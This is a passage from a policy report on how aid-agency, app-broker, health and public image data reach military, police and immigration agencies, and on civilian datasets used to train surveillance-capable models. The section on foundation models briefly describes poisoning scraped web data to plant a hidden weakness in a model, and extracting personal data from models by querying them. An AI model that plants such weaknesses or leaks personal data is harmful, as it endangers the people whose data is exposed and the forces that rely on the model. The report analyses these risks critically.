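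Martin and Tsui, in *Undoing Platform Humanitarianism*, take the partnership's survival as a sign that objections from the public and the aid sector cannot stop such arrangements. But the lack of an exit strategy suggests that WFP may simply have found it too difficult to leave after seven years. The May 2026 breach of WFP's Gaza registration system does not settle the question, since WFP says the breach had nothing to do with Palantir's software.

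### The coordination center for Gaza

In October 2025, after a ceasefire in Gaza, the United States set up the Civil-Military Coordination Center in a three-storey warehouse in southern Israel. About 200 American troops work there. The Americans have one floor and the Israelis another, and both meet aid workers and donor governments on a shared floor. AlTaher's *The warehouse near Gaza bridging perspectives on aid delivery* reconstructs how the center works from the accounts of anonymous sources in aid groups.

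These people saw advantages. One said it was the first time everyone had been "talking to each other in real time". Aid groups could complain directly about Israeli limits on goods such as tents and medical kits, which Israel treats as having possible military uses. Another source said that American officers, who know how supply chains normally run, quickly noticed when this one wasn't running normally and came to see that the obstacles were deliberate rather than logistical.

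Press reports also say that Palantir tracks aid convoys from the center. AlTaher does not mention the company, and no named official in that account confirms this role. According to the article, Cogat, the Israeli military body that oversees the occupied Palestinian territories, counted 1,899 lorries entering Gaza in October, or about 61 a day. The ceasefire agreement called for 600 a day.

Israel already knew how many lorries crossed into Gaza because Cogat counted them. Tracking convoys after the crossing would also show where each one stopped, for how long and which group received the load. With several weeks of this data, an analyst could draw the same kind of map as from WFP's delivery records.

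Aid groups tell armies where their convoys are so that the convoys are not attacked, a practice called humanitarian notification. Notification requires only a route and a time, and an army has no need to keep the history once the lorries have arrived, but a tracking system can store every journey.

Palantir's presence would also matter less here than at WFP. Aid workers at the center share a building with officers of a party to the conflict, who can write down what they hear in meetings even if the software is perfectly secure.

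### The Gaza Humanitarian Foundation

Earlier in 2025 the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, a private body backed by the US government, handled most food distribution outside the UN system. It handed out food at four sites in southern and central Gaza. AlTaher cites UN figures of at least 1,400 deaths in stampedes and massacres connected with this system. Armed contractors worked at the sites, and some reportedly fired live ammunition at people who had come for food.

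In August 2025 the foundation began a pilot in which people could reserve a food parcel online. Southey, a researcher on human rights law, writes in *The Cost of Aid* that they had to create an account linked to personal information and photo identification. The foundation presented the pilot as help for people who do badly when food goes to whoever arrives first. That is a reasonable aim, since injured or elderly people are unlikely to arrive first. But Southey argues that the pilot created two tiers of access, in which people who gave their data could secure food and everyone else risked going without.

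Southey also cites reports that the foundation experimented with biometrics, possibly including compulsory facial-recognition scans at the sites. He does not say how many people the foundation scanned or what happened to the images, and he includes no response from the foundation.

The reservation system would matter even if nobody scanned a face at the gate, because photo identification supplies the reference photographs of named people that facial recognition needs. Software can use these photographs for authentication, which compares the person at the gate with the photograph attached to the booking, or for identification, which searches for that person's face among everyone on file or on a list of wanted people. The same camera can be used for both, so a person in the queue could not tell which one was in use.

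Southey fears that data from the sites could reach Israeli targeting systems, and argues that collecting it could then become part of how a war is fought, but does not document a transfer.

### Contract terms that keep purposes apart

A contract can make it harder for a supplier or site operator to use civilian data for military customers. Southey wants contracts to ban onward transfer to parties to the conflict, limit access by job role, and require notice of breaches and proof of deletion when the work ends. In 2019 Responsible Data also asked WFP to stop Palantir from applying models built on WFP's data to other datasets, and to agree on a procedure for ending the partnership. The table compares the main terms with what is known about WFP's contract.

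| Term | What it would do | What is known at WFP |
|---|---|---|
| No onward transfer or reuse | Stop the supplier from passing on data, or lessons drawn from it | WFP claims full control; auditors reportedly flagged a "performance improvement" clause |
| Separate instance | Keep WFP's data on a copy of the software with no link to other customers | Not public |
| Audit | Let someone check who opened the data and why | WFP's own auditors reviewed the partnership in 2025; campaigners still want an independent public review |
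| Deletion | Make the supplier destroy its copies and prove it | Not public |
| Exit plan | Let WFP move its data and work elsewhere | The 2025 auditors found none that was clearly defined |

If the contract bans only the transfer of WFP's files, Palantir could still build what it learned from them into a product that the Pentagon buys. The ban therefore has to cover models and methods as well as files. Keeping WFP's data in a separate instance would stop other customers from searching it, but an engineer with administrator access still could unless WFP encrypts the data and holds the only keys. An auditor could catch that engineer if the system logs every access and the supplier cannot edit the log. Proof of deletion would cover only the stored files, not the models or methods developed from them.

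The exit plan is the most important of these terms because the others depend on it. If WFP found that Palantir had broken its promises, its strongest threat would be to leave, but Palantir could ignore that threat if leaving would stop food deliveries. Responsible Data warned in 2019 that WFP's datasets would be hard to separate from Palantir's software. Six years later, WFP's auditors reported that it still had no clear way out. If WFP signed for another five years without securing one, it gave up its best opportunity to bargain for it.

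Much less is known about the other two operations. Southey reports that the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation disclosed little about its procedures, and presents these contract terms as ones donors should demand, not ones the foundation had accepted. AlTaher's account of the coordination center mentions no rules on what the armies there may record or keep. A contract with a software company would not restrict those armies, because it would bind only the company. Aid groups would need a written commitment from the American and Israeli militaries and a way to check that they kept it.

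## How commercial and health data reach military and security agencies

Armies can get data about civilians without involving an aid agency. They can buy location data on millions of phones from companies that collect it through ordinary apps. Governments can also seek data from health services, which hold patients' addresses and sometimes their DNA.

### From a prayer app to an analyst

Cox (2020), in *How the U.S. Military Buys Location Data from Ordinary Apps*, used procurement records, interviews with developers and tests on phones to follow location data from apps to the US military. A record travels roughly like this:

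1. Someone installs an app and lets it use the phone's location. Muslim Pro, which had more than 98 million downloads, uses the location to show the direction of Mecca.
2. Code inside the app sends the location to a data broker. The broker X-Mode paid developers to include its software development kit, a ready-made bundle of code. An app with 50,000 daily users in the United States earned its developer $1,500 a month. Other firms collect locations from advertising auctions, in which details about a phone go to every company bidding to show its owner an advert. A company can keep those details even if it loses.
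3. The broker pools the data and sells it. X-Mode had its code in about 400 apps and said it tracked 25 million devices a month in the United States and 40 million elsewhere.
4. A government contractor buys the data and uses it in work for a military customer.
5. An analyst searches it. In Locate X, a product from the company Babel Street, a user can draw a shape on a map, see the devices recorded there and follow one of them to the other places it has been.

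X-Mode and Babel Street belonged to separate supply chains. Cox observed the prayer app Muslim Pro sending X-Mode a phone's precise location, the time, the phone's model and the name of its wifi network. X-Mode's website had listed two military contractors as customers. US Special Operations Command, which runs counterterrorism operations abroad, paid about $90,600 in April 2020 for extra licences to Babel Street's Locate X and a text-analysis product. Cox did not show that Locate X contained data from Muslim Pro and knew of no operation that had used location data from apps, so the use of the prayer app's data to find or attack people is feared but not documented.

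A spokesman for the command confirmed the purchase and said the software supported missions overseas. He said the command followed procedures to protect Americans' privacy and rights, but gave no such assurance for anyone else. X-Mode said it licensed data to a few technology companies that might work with armed forces, and that this work was international and mostly concerned counterterrorism, cybersecurity and predicting COVID-19 hotspots. But Senator Ron Wyden said X-Mode's lawyers had told his office that the company was also selling data from phones inside the United States to US military customers, through contractors. Neither Babel Street nor Muslim Pro answered Cox's questions, but after publication Muslim Pro said it would stop sharing data with X-Mode.

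X-Mode's contracts required apps to get their users' consent, but no technical barrier stopped apps from sending data without it. Muslim Pro's privacy policy did not mention X-Mode. Another app, a spirit level for hanging shelves, told users that their data would help with advertising and research on traffic and crowds. Its developer said he had missed the two military contractors among X-Mode's customers, so even users who read the full notice could not have knowingly agreed to military use.

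The Markup (2022) later obtained X-Mode data from a former employee, and a second former employee said it looked authentic. The Markup also found that Life360, an app parents use to track their children's location, had sold precise location data to about a dozen companies, including X-Mode.

This data carries a device identifier instead of a name, so brokers usually describe it as anonymous, but a few of the places a phone has been are often enough to show whose it is. A former Babel Street employee told Cox that "we could absolutely deanonymize a person".

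### Why buying can avoid a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts government searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant, a judge's permission based on evidence, to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location history. A separate statute restricts what phone companies and online services may give the government voluntarily, but it mostly doesn't cover brokers that have no direct dealings with the phone's owner. An agency that buys data from such a broker isn't forcing anyone to hand it over, so it doesn't need a judge's permission.

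The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, told Wyden in a January 2021 memo that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for data it bought. It said it had allowed staff to search the locations of American phones five times in two and a half years. The Supreme Court has not settled whether the agency is right.

Intelligence agencies say the customers for this data include foreign adversaries. That is a reason to restrict sales to everyone, or to let the Pentagon check whether American soldiers' movements are on sale. Defenders of government purchases cite the data's availability to other buyers, but this does not explain why the government should be free to search the data for people it suspects, since it can arrest them or, abroad, kill them.

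A warrant rule would also do little for most of the people in this report, such as a Muslim Pro user in Somalia or Iraq, because the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect foreigners outside the United States.

### Rules for buyers and sellers

In May 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the 18 members of the US intelligence community, released its *Intelligence Community Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information*. The framework sets common minimum standards for buying and handling commercial data but, according to the Intelligence Community's *Commercially Available Information*, lets each agency adapt its approach to its mission. Just Security's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Policy Framework for Commercially Available Information* notes that stricter rules apply to data that the agencies themselves judge to be sensitive.

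A formal policy memorandum has since replaced the framework. *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*, a summary of the memorandum, lists requirements to assess, approve, safeguard and report on sensitive purchases. It dates the memorandum's latest amendment to February 2025. ODNI still lists the memorandum on its *Policies* page, which also says that intelligence policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction".

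These rules govern how agencies buy data but do not stop them from buying it. Paul Lekas, of a trade association for the software and information industry, praised the framework but acknowledged that the purchased data includes material that agencies would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The rules also bind only members of the intelligence community, so they do not cover Special Operations Command, which bought Locate X.

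Even the agencies that must follow the rules may struggle to apply them, because they may not know what sensitive data they have. The Brennan Center (2026), a law institute that wants purchases restricted, cites a working group that ODNI commissioned. The group warned that nobody in the intelligence community knew precisely what the agencies had bought or how they used it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, has acted against the sellers. In January 2024 it announced an order barring X-Mode, by then renamed Outlogic, from selling or sharing data about visits to sensitive places such as clinics and places of worship. The FTC had accused the company of failing to tell users that their data would go to government contractors for national-security purposes. In December 2024 the FTC announced a similar order against Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel.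 According to Cox, Venntel had sold location data to the border and tax authorities.

The order against Gravy Analytics and Venntel makes exceptions for national security and law enforcement, so it can stop an advertiser from buying a record of someone's visit to a mosque while still allowing some sales to the government. The orders also bind only the companies named in them. They help everyone whose data those companies would otherwise have sold to private customers, but they only weakly limit military use.

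### Purchases and legislation in 2026

In early 2026, the Pentagon resisted a limit on its use of bought data. Anthropic, an AI company whose models the Pentagon was using, asked for a contract term barring the Pentagon from collecting Americans' public information in bulk, including their locations and web browsing. The Pentagon refused, according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026). The Decoder, relaying a New York Times report, adds that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, had pushed for permission to collect and process such commercial data.

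Michael held that no extra term was needed because the law and Pentagon policy already barred mass surveillance of Americans. beSpacific's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* objects that this assurance means little if the government does not count buying records as surveillance. The objection is strong, because if the Pentagon thought existing law already forbade what Anthropic wanted to forbid, it would have given up very little by agreeing to the term.

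The refusal matters more now that software can analyze the data. An analyst using Locate X can follow only a limited number of phones in a day, but an AI model could search the movements of a whole city and flag people for the analyst to examine.

In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but the Senate did not. The Brennan Center says the act would bar law enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need legal authority to demand. The *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, a bill led by Wyden, contains a part with the same name that would stop federal law enforcement from buying personal data from brokers.

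Campaigners such as the Project On Government Oversight (POGO) wanted Congress to attach a ban to the renewal of Section 702, which let intelligence agencies make American companies hand over foreigners' communications without a court order for each target. The agencies badly wanted the law renewed, which gave reformers bargaining power. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026). *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) explains that collection still continues under a one-year certification that a court approved in March.

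In November, some senior Democrats were pushing to renew Section 702 before the newly elected Congress took over (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to renew it through the annual defence bill, and expects the new Democratic majority to reform the law otherwise. If the plan works, reformers lose their best chance to add a ban on data purchases. The lapse of Section 702 did not stop agencies from buying data, because they never needed the law to do so.

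### BGI's prenatal tests and military research

BGI, a genetics company in Shenzhen, sells a prenatal test called NIFTY, which checks fragments of fetal DNA in a pregnant woman's blood for conditions such as Down's syndrome. The test also reads a good deal of the woman's own DNA, which can be useful for research long after she has her result.

In July 2021 Reuters reported, based on more than 100 public documents, that BGI had worked with Chinese military hospitals to develop and improve its prenatal tests. More than eight million women in China and dozens of other countries had taken the tests. Reuters also found that BGI had used a military supercomputer to reanalyse data from them. That research mapped viruses in Chinese women, looked for genetic signs of mental illness, and compared Tibetans and Uyghurs, two minorities under heavy state surveillance, with other groups.

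BGI said it had developed the test by itself, and that the Chinese authorities had never asked for or received NIFTY data for national security or defence. It also said it destroyed samples and data from women overseas within five years. Reuters found no evidence that BGI had broken its privacy agreements with patients.

The researchers published their joint work, and it is the only health case here that involves a military. But China's military hospitals also treat civilians, and doctors there have ordinary medical reasons to improve a prenatal test. Borrowing a supercomputer does not prove that its owner kept the data. In 2022 the US Defense Department put BGI's main publicly traded subsidiary on its list of Chinese military companies, a decision that BGI disputes. US government advisers had warned in 2021 that a huge genetic database, analysed with AI, could give China a military advantage,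 but no published evidence shows that the Chinese military has used the tests to target anyone.

### Police and the health checks in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, the region in north-western China where most Uyghurs live, received data gathered through medical examinations. Human Rights Watch reported in December 2017 that the authorities were collecting DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from all residents between 12 and 65. The age limits did not apply to people the authorities considered a threat or to their relatives. Officials and police took the fingerprints and iris scans at people's homes or at collection points. Health workers collected the DNA and blood types through a free medical examination programme called Physicals for All.

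Human Rights Watch based this account largely on official guidelines, which assigned the tasks to different departments. State media reported that nearly 19 million people took the examinations in 2017. The programme was officially voluntary, but one resident told Human Rights Watch that local officials insisted on attendance. It was unclear whether patients knew that their samples could go to the police.

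The Chinese foreign ministry called the report untrue, and the regional government later denied taking DNA in the free examinations. The guidelines are better evidence than the denial, because officials wrote them as instructions to their own staff before foreigners criticised the programme. They document what the authorities planned, but not how many of the 19 million people gave DNA or how often the police used it.

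The examinations also had medical value, particularly for villagers who seldom saw a doctor. This made them an efficient way to collect samples, since people who would avoid a police station might still go to a clinic.

### Medicaid and immigration enforcement

Medicaid is the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Each state runs its own programme and must report every member's name, address, date of birth and immigration status to the federal government each month, according to California's *Statement from the Department of Health Care Services*. In June 2025 federal health officials passed some of this data to the Department of Homeland Security. The following month they agreed to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the department's deportation agency, access to databases with records of more than 78 million people.

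More than twenty states sued over the sharing of Medicaid data with ICE. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* describes the first ruling, of 12 August 2025. Judge Vince Chhabria saw nothing inherently unlawful in using health-department data for immigration enforcement. But ICE had a longstanding policy against using Medicaid data this way, and patients and states had relied on it, so he blocked the sharing of the suing states' data until the agencies had thought the change through and explained it.

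After the agencies wrote their explanations, the judge let part of the plan go ahead on 29 December. His *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) allows ICE to receive addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth, Medicaid numbers and immigration status, but only for people living in the country unlawfully. He relied on a statute under which federal agencies "shall" give Homeland Security information about the identity and location of foreigners. Health-privacy rules did not prevent this, because they have exceptions for law enforcement. The order still barred ICE from receiving medical records, or any file from which officials could not separate citizens and lawful residents.

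The order protects only the data of the 22 states that sued. The court set no limits on what ICE can get from the other 28, as the Bangor Daily News (2026) pointed out.

ICE has software that can use such addresses. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’*, also by Cox, describes a tool built for ICE by Palantir, whose software WFP uses. ELITE puts possible deportation targets on a map. Clicking on a person opens a file with their photograph, date of birth and address, and a score out of 100 for how likely the address is to be current. The score depends on where the address came from and how recent it is. A leaked user guide gives 98.95 and 77.25 as example scores and names the health department as one source of addresses.

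That department runs Medicaid, so the EFF, a digital-rights group, concluded that Medicaid data was reaching ELITE. This is probably correct, but the department also runs programmes for refugees and migrant children, and addresses from those programmes could explain the entry in the guide. In a letter to the EFF, Palantir (2026) confirmed that the tool draws on "limited data shared by other departments" but did not name Medicaid.

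Cox reported, based partly on an ICE official's sworn testimony, that ICE used ELITE to find areas where many people it might detain could be living. Palantir says the tool is for locating specific people, such as those with final deportation orders or serious criminal charges, not for choosing places. But a map of individual addresses also shows where they cluster. The DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* lists ELITE as using generative AI to extract addresses from warrants and criminal records. Officials first presumed this use to be "high-impact" and then decided it was not.

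Nine days after the December order, health officials sent ICE a dataset on millions of people, including some in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. At a hearing on 30 April 2026, the government agreed to temporarily stop using the states' data (Adlin 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). In late May, after officials admitted sharing too much data, the judge paused the transfers.

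ICE was supposed to delete the data it should not have received. In July health officials accidentally sent the large dataset again. ICE said it had deleted this second copy without using it for enforcement, then searched more widely and found that half a dozen users still had the January file. Court filings also showed that ICE had passed the January data to Palantir, according to NHPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (2026). The filings NHPR describes do not establish that anyone loaded the file into ELITE.

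Palantir said that it had purged the dataset on the government's instructions. When the states asked how this had been verified, officials answered that the file had been sent over a Microsoft Teams chat and that they had deleted it from there. Palantir had told the EFF that its platforms keep a permanent log of everything users do in them, but such a log cannot record what happens to a file sent by chat.

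On 3 September the judge ruled that ICE cannot have the Medicaid data of people with valid visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. He told the two sides to work out protection for others who are in the country lawfully but temporarily, such as people whose home countries the government considers too dangerous to return to. These rulings narrow whose records ICE can get but do not restore the old policy of keeping Medicaid data out of immigration enforcement altogether. California's health department warns its members that cancelling their coverage now will not erase the data ICE already has.

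## Civilian images, maps and text as training data for military models

Deleting a file prevents people from looking up records in it, but does not change a model already trained on it. Looking up a record endangers the person it describes, while training a model on the data can endanger people who are not in it. For example, a model trained on photographs of students in North Carolina may help police track people in Xinjiang.

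### What stays in the model

The adjustable numbers inside a model are its weights, and a large model has billions of them. After each training example, software moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the model's error:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error

Suppose a weight is 0.500, the slope for one photograph is 0.2 and the step size is 0.01. The weight moves to 0.498. Training on the next photograph starts from 0.498, which slightly changes that photograph's slope and every later step. After millions of steps, nobody can isolate the first photograph's contribution to the weight and subtract it.

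Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a model. Under the strict standard, the resulting model must be indistinguishable from one retrained without that data. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls meeting this standard computationally infeasible for large language models. One technique divides the training data into parts and saves intermediate versions of the model, so that engineers can retrain only the affected part, but even this takes too much computation at that scale. Methods that need less computation only approximate the result of retraining, and it is hard to verify that they have worked.

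A model can also keep an ability when it can no longer reproduce the examples it learned from. *Position* (2026), a paper on the loose use of the word "unlearning", describes a model trained on mathematical reasoning data that its developer had no right to use. If the model still solves hard problems, that data may still influence it even when it can't reproduce any of the data. Similarly, a face-recognition model that can't reproduce any of its training photographs can still recognise faces, which is the only ability an army would need from it.

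### From public data to a military system

Civilian data typically enters a military model through these steps:

1. Researchers or companies collect pictures and text, mostly from the web, and pay people to label some of it, for instance by drawing a box around every lorry.
2. In pretraining, engineers train a model on this general data. A vision model learns edges, textures and shapes. A language model learns to predict text and picks up facts about the world, including facts about people.
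3. In fine-tuning, engineers continue the training on a smaller, specialised set, such as drone footage in which analysts have marked armoured vehicles. The model can already tell shapes apart, so it needs far fewer of these examples.
4. The engineers test the model, sometimes on a public dataset so that they can compare it with others.
5. In deployment, the model receives live video or reports and returns boxes, names or summaries. The civilian data is no longer there.

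Researchers often publish details of pretraining and testing, but armies seldom publish details of fine-tuning or deployment. Outsiders can therefore usually document that a military laboratory worked with civilian data, but not that soldiers used any resulting model.

### Faces from the web and from a campus

In 2016 Microsoft Research published MS-Celeb-1M, a set of about ten million photographs of nearly 100,000 people, to help researchers train face recognition. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, reported that nobody had asked the people for consent. Microsoft described them as celebrities, but Adam Harvey, who investigates such datasets, counted 798 journalists among them in *Microsoft Celeb* (2021). Microsoft also released the names, without pictures, of 900,000 other people whose faces researchers could collect.

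China's National University of Defense Technology is overseen by the country's top military body. Its researchers used the photographs in a paper with Microsoft colleagues on estimating a scene's lighting from a face, which could help with 3D face recognition. Harvey also found the dataset in papers from SenseTime, a company that supplied surveillance technology to the authorities in Xinjiang until April 2019.

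The other well-known case is DukeMTMC. In 2014, researchers at Duke University in North Carolina set up eight cameras on campus and recorded more than 14 hours of video of some 2,000 people, mostly students walking between classes, to improve software that follows people from one camera to the next. Others used the footage for person re-identification, or recognising someone in another camera's view, often from clothes and build because the face is too small to read. The National University of Defense Technology and the Chinese army's engineering university tested software on the footage, according to the Duke Chronicle's *A Duke study recorded thousands of students’ faces* (2019).

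However, DukeMTMC was never purely civilian. The US Army Research Laboratory helped pay for it, as Harvey points out in *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021), and research supported by the US Department of Homeland Security also used it.

Published papers document all this use in research, but none of them shows troops using a tracking system. Military universities also do ordinary computer science, and a paper on lighting has little to do with weapons. Work on following pedestrians between surveillance cameras is much closer to what a security service would use.

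Governments have supplied some of the faces used to train face recognition models. In *Transnational Flows of Face Recognition Image Training Data*, a study for the Munich Security Conference, Harvey counted more than 24 million photographs in 30 public datasets, all collected without explicit consent. At least 8,428 came from the Flickr pages of embassies, mostly American. The National University of Defense Technology was among the institutions that used these embassy photographs in research.

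### Withdrawn datasets stay in use

Microsoft and Duke withdrew the two datasets in spring 2019, after Harvey and the Financial Times reported who was using them. Microsoft said only that "the research challenge is over". One of DukeMTMC's creators apologised. Princeton CITP, a technology-policy centre, explains that the Duke researchers had departed from their university's ethics rules by filming outdoors and releasing the data without protections.

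Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, studied what the withdrawals achieved. For MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC and an older set, Labeled Faces in the Wild, they listed the derivatives, meaning edited or relabelled copies and models trained on the pictures. They then searched a citation database for papers that cited any of these and analysed 946 of them. In their 20 percent sample, papers published in 2020 used DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times. If the sample is representative, papers used the two sets or their derivatives about 635 times that year, the first full year after the withdrawal.

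Most of this use went through derivatives. Peng and colleagues examined 41 of them and found that 21 made a new application possible. A version of DukeMTMC cropped for re-identification, which could apparently be produced automatically, became far more popular than the original. Twenty public code repositories still offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, so a developer could benefit from the photographs without downloading them. These counts are minimums, because the search missed some derivatives. They are also a poor measure of military use, because armies can use a dataset without publishing anything.

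Researchers still use faces from MS-Celeb-1M seven years after its withdrawal. *Beyond Real Faces* (2025) notes that leading conferences now caution against using withdrawn data, and proposes computer-generated faces instead. *FunFace* (2026) reports results on data derived from MS-Celeb-1M to allow comparison with earlier methods, but acknowledges the withdrawal and declines to share the data. *How Private is Private?* (2026) uses another dataset derived from MS-Celeb-1M to test software that hides people's identities. Some of this use may therefore protect people, but it also gives laboratories a reason to keep copies of the data.

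### How much of the field feeds surveillance

Pratyusha Ria Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues studied the whole field of computer vision, the part of AI that interprets images, in a 2025 Nature paper. According to Nature Asia's press release (2025), they analysed more than 19,000 papers from the field's main conference between 1990 and 2020 and more than 23,000 patents that cite them. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s. In a random subset of 100 papers and patents, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about humans. The United States and China produced by far the most papers that led to surveillance patents.

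The study is good evidence that researchers seldom work on images without people in them. It is weaker evidence about armies, because a patent describes only what someone might build, and "extracting data about humans" also includes systems that make a car brake for a pedestrian.

In *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, Garcia and Katirai (2026) listed 469 companies and research institutes that had sponsored the three main computer vision conferences between 2004 and 2024, then searched websites, news reports and six databases for military or surveillance work. They found such work for 44 percent of the sponsors, 136 with military ties and 70 with ties to surveillance only. About 30 percent of these did not advertise the connection. Among firms that collect and label data, the share was almost 79 percent.

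This method counts a sponsor with one defence contract as military, even if it mostly sells cloud storage or phones. Garcia and Katirai also accept that sponsorship cannot show how a particular paper's research was used in a weapon. But one of their cases shows how a company could benefit from well-meant research. At a 2020 conference, AnyVision funded the prizes and labelled the images for a contest to reduce gender and skin-colour bias in face recognition. The company's systems were in use across the occupied Palestinian territories, where making face recognition more accurate on darker skin also makes it more effective for surveillance.

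### Satellite pictures for soldiers and for disaster relief

Data also moves from defence agencies to civilians. The best examples are two collections of labelled satellite pictures that Pentagon staff helped to create.

Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018) published *xView*, a dataset of about a million labelled objects in 60 classes, from fishing boats to cargo trucks, in imagery covering 1,400 square kilometres. Several of them worked at the Pentagon's unit for adopting commercial technology, now called the Defense Innovation Unit, or at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the US military and spy agencies. They proposed civilian uses, such as estimating populations and finding damage after disasters. But in their first tests, software trained on it was good at finding cargo planes and helicopters and scored below 1 percent on huts and tents, so it would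 have been more useful for watching an airfield than for counting shelters in a camp.

The later dataset, *xBD* (Gupta, Hosfelt and colleagues, 2019), had the narrower purpose of saving relief agencies from sending people into danger to inspect buildings. It paired pictures from before and after 19 disasters. Annotators outlined 850,736 buildings and graded the damage from 0 (none) to 3 (destroyed), on a scale developed with advice from firefighters, the US disaster agency FEMA, NASA and the California Air National Guard. Experts checked random samples, found 2 to 3 percent of the labels wrong and corrected them.

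Civilian researchers still rely on the xBD dataset. *From Pixels to Semantics* (2026), for example, uses its images of an Oklahoma tornado and a hurricane to improve damage detection. Without the defence agencies, relief workers might not have had a dataset this large.

An army also needs to know which buildings are still standing after its air strikes. A model trained on xBD would be a reasonable starting point. However, Gupta and colleagues stress that damage looks different across disasters and regions, so the army would have to fine-tune the model on images of air-strike damage. Neither dataset's paper reports such a use. Garcia and Katirai describe a similar problem with landmine detection. NATO has funded research on finding mines by using drones to watch trained honeybees, a method that could help reopen farmland after a war or clear a path for advancing troops during one.

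### Personal data in commercial foundation models

Developers train foundation models on far more than labelled pictures. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that this makes commercial models a military risk that governments have largely ignored. In their view, policymakers worry too much about chatbots helping someone build a biological or nuclear weapon, and too little about intelligence, surveillance and target selection, for which armies already use AI.

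Khlaaf and colleagues point out that the training data for commercial models includes personal information that companies have scraped from the web or bought from brokers. This information is useful for surveillance as well as advertising. Developers cannot reliably remove it from a trained model, and attackers can recover some of it by querying the model. Trying to delete a record through unlearning may make matters worse, because an attacker who compares the model before and after the deletion can reconstruct the record. The paper concludes that limits on selling personal data should also cover models trained on it, and that governments may have to keep both military systems and personal data separate from commercial models.

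Another argument against training military models on web data is that it makes them less secure. Anyone can publish a web page, so an enemy can plant material that a developer later scrapes, building a hidden weakness into a model that an army uses. Armies normally demand a record of where every component came from, but no developer can supply one for billions of web pages and the work of thousands of anonymous labellers.

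The security argument is the more convincing of the two. A foundation model is a poor source of facts about an ordinary person, because it has memorized few private individuals and generates false details about others. An agency that can buy phone locations from a broker would do better to search those. Several examples in *Mind the Gap* also concern data that somebody gives a model during use. In one, people used smart glasses and a face-search service to find web pages about a stranger, then passed the pages to a language model, which extracted the stranger's name and job. Removing personal data from the training set would not have prevented that.

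The paper also acknowledges that the Israeli systems it cites as a precedent, including Lavender, are not foundation models. How such systems score individuals is a separate question from what a language model has memorised.

Separate military models would solve only part of the problem. Khlaaf and colleagues say these models would still make errors and leak training data, and they ask governments to find out whether the models would be more accurate rather than assume so. An army that trained its own model on less data might well get a worse one, whose mistakes in choosing targets could also kill people.

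The Pentagon has adopted commercial models despite early security concerns. In September 2023 the Navy's chief information officer advised against using them in operations because of their "inherent security vulnerabilities". By the following year, Microsoft had proposed using OpenAI's image generator to train battlefield software, and the contractor Primer was advertising automatic targeting reports written from public sources. By early 2026 the Pentagon was using Anthropic's models and had made a deal with OpenAI. Its dispute with Anthropic was over the company's refusal to lift its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, not over the personal data used to train the models.

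### Pokémon Go and drone navigation

In June 2026 the Dutch newspapers Trouw and de Volkskrant reported that a US defence contractor was preparing to equip drones with technology built with the help of Pokémon Go players. Players of the mobile game can earn rewards by filming statues, fountains and other landmarks. Kotaku puts the number of scans at roughly 30 billion, while The Decoder's *Pokémon Go data helped train AI now linked to military drones* puts it in the millions. The larger figure probably counts individual images.

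Niantic, which made Pokémon Go, used the scans to train models that work out a camera's position from its images. When Niantic sold its games to Scopely, the mapping business became a separate company, Niantic Spatial. In December 2025, Niantic Spatial partnered with Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence, whose satellite images went into xBD. The two companies want drones and people on the ground to share exact positions when an enemy jams GPS, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Niantic says Pokémon Go data isn't training military drones*. Vantor also has a US Army contract worth up to $217 million for 3D terrain data.

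The companies deny that the game's data is part of the deal. They told Guardian Australia (*Pokémon Go data trained AI that could assist military drones*) that Vantor had received no ground scans, but confirmed that the scans had trained Niantic's foundation models. Niantic Spatial said that players had opted in to scanning under the terms in force at the time. It told Kotaku that it no longer receives data from the game, though this does not affect what its models have already learned. According to DroneXL (2026), which draws on the Dutch reporting, Vantor first said that it would not use the game's data, then declined to say whether the model it plans to deploy had learned from the scans.

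The companies acknowledge the training and the partnership, but the use of a scan-trained model in a military drone is undocumented. The denials mostly concern the transfer of scans, which Vantor would not need if it had the model. Millions of players' films of places such as a fountain in Utrecht can train a model to match two views of the same place. That ability could help a drone navigate over a battlefield no player has visited, although any one of the films would hardly help.

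Tom Sulston of Digital Rights Watch, an Australian campaign group, called the use of civilian data for military purposes troubling and noted that most people do not read long terms of service. Even a player who read them would have struggled to foresee a partnership with a defence contractor years later.

### Licences that restrict use

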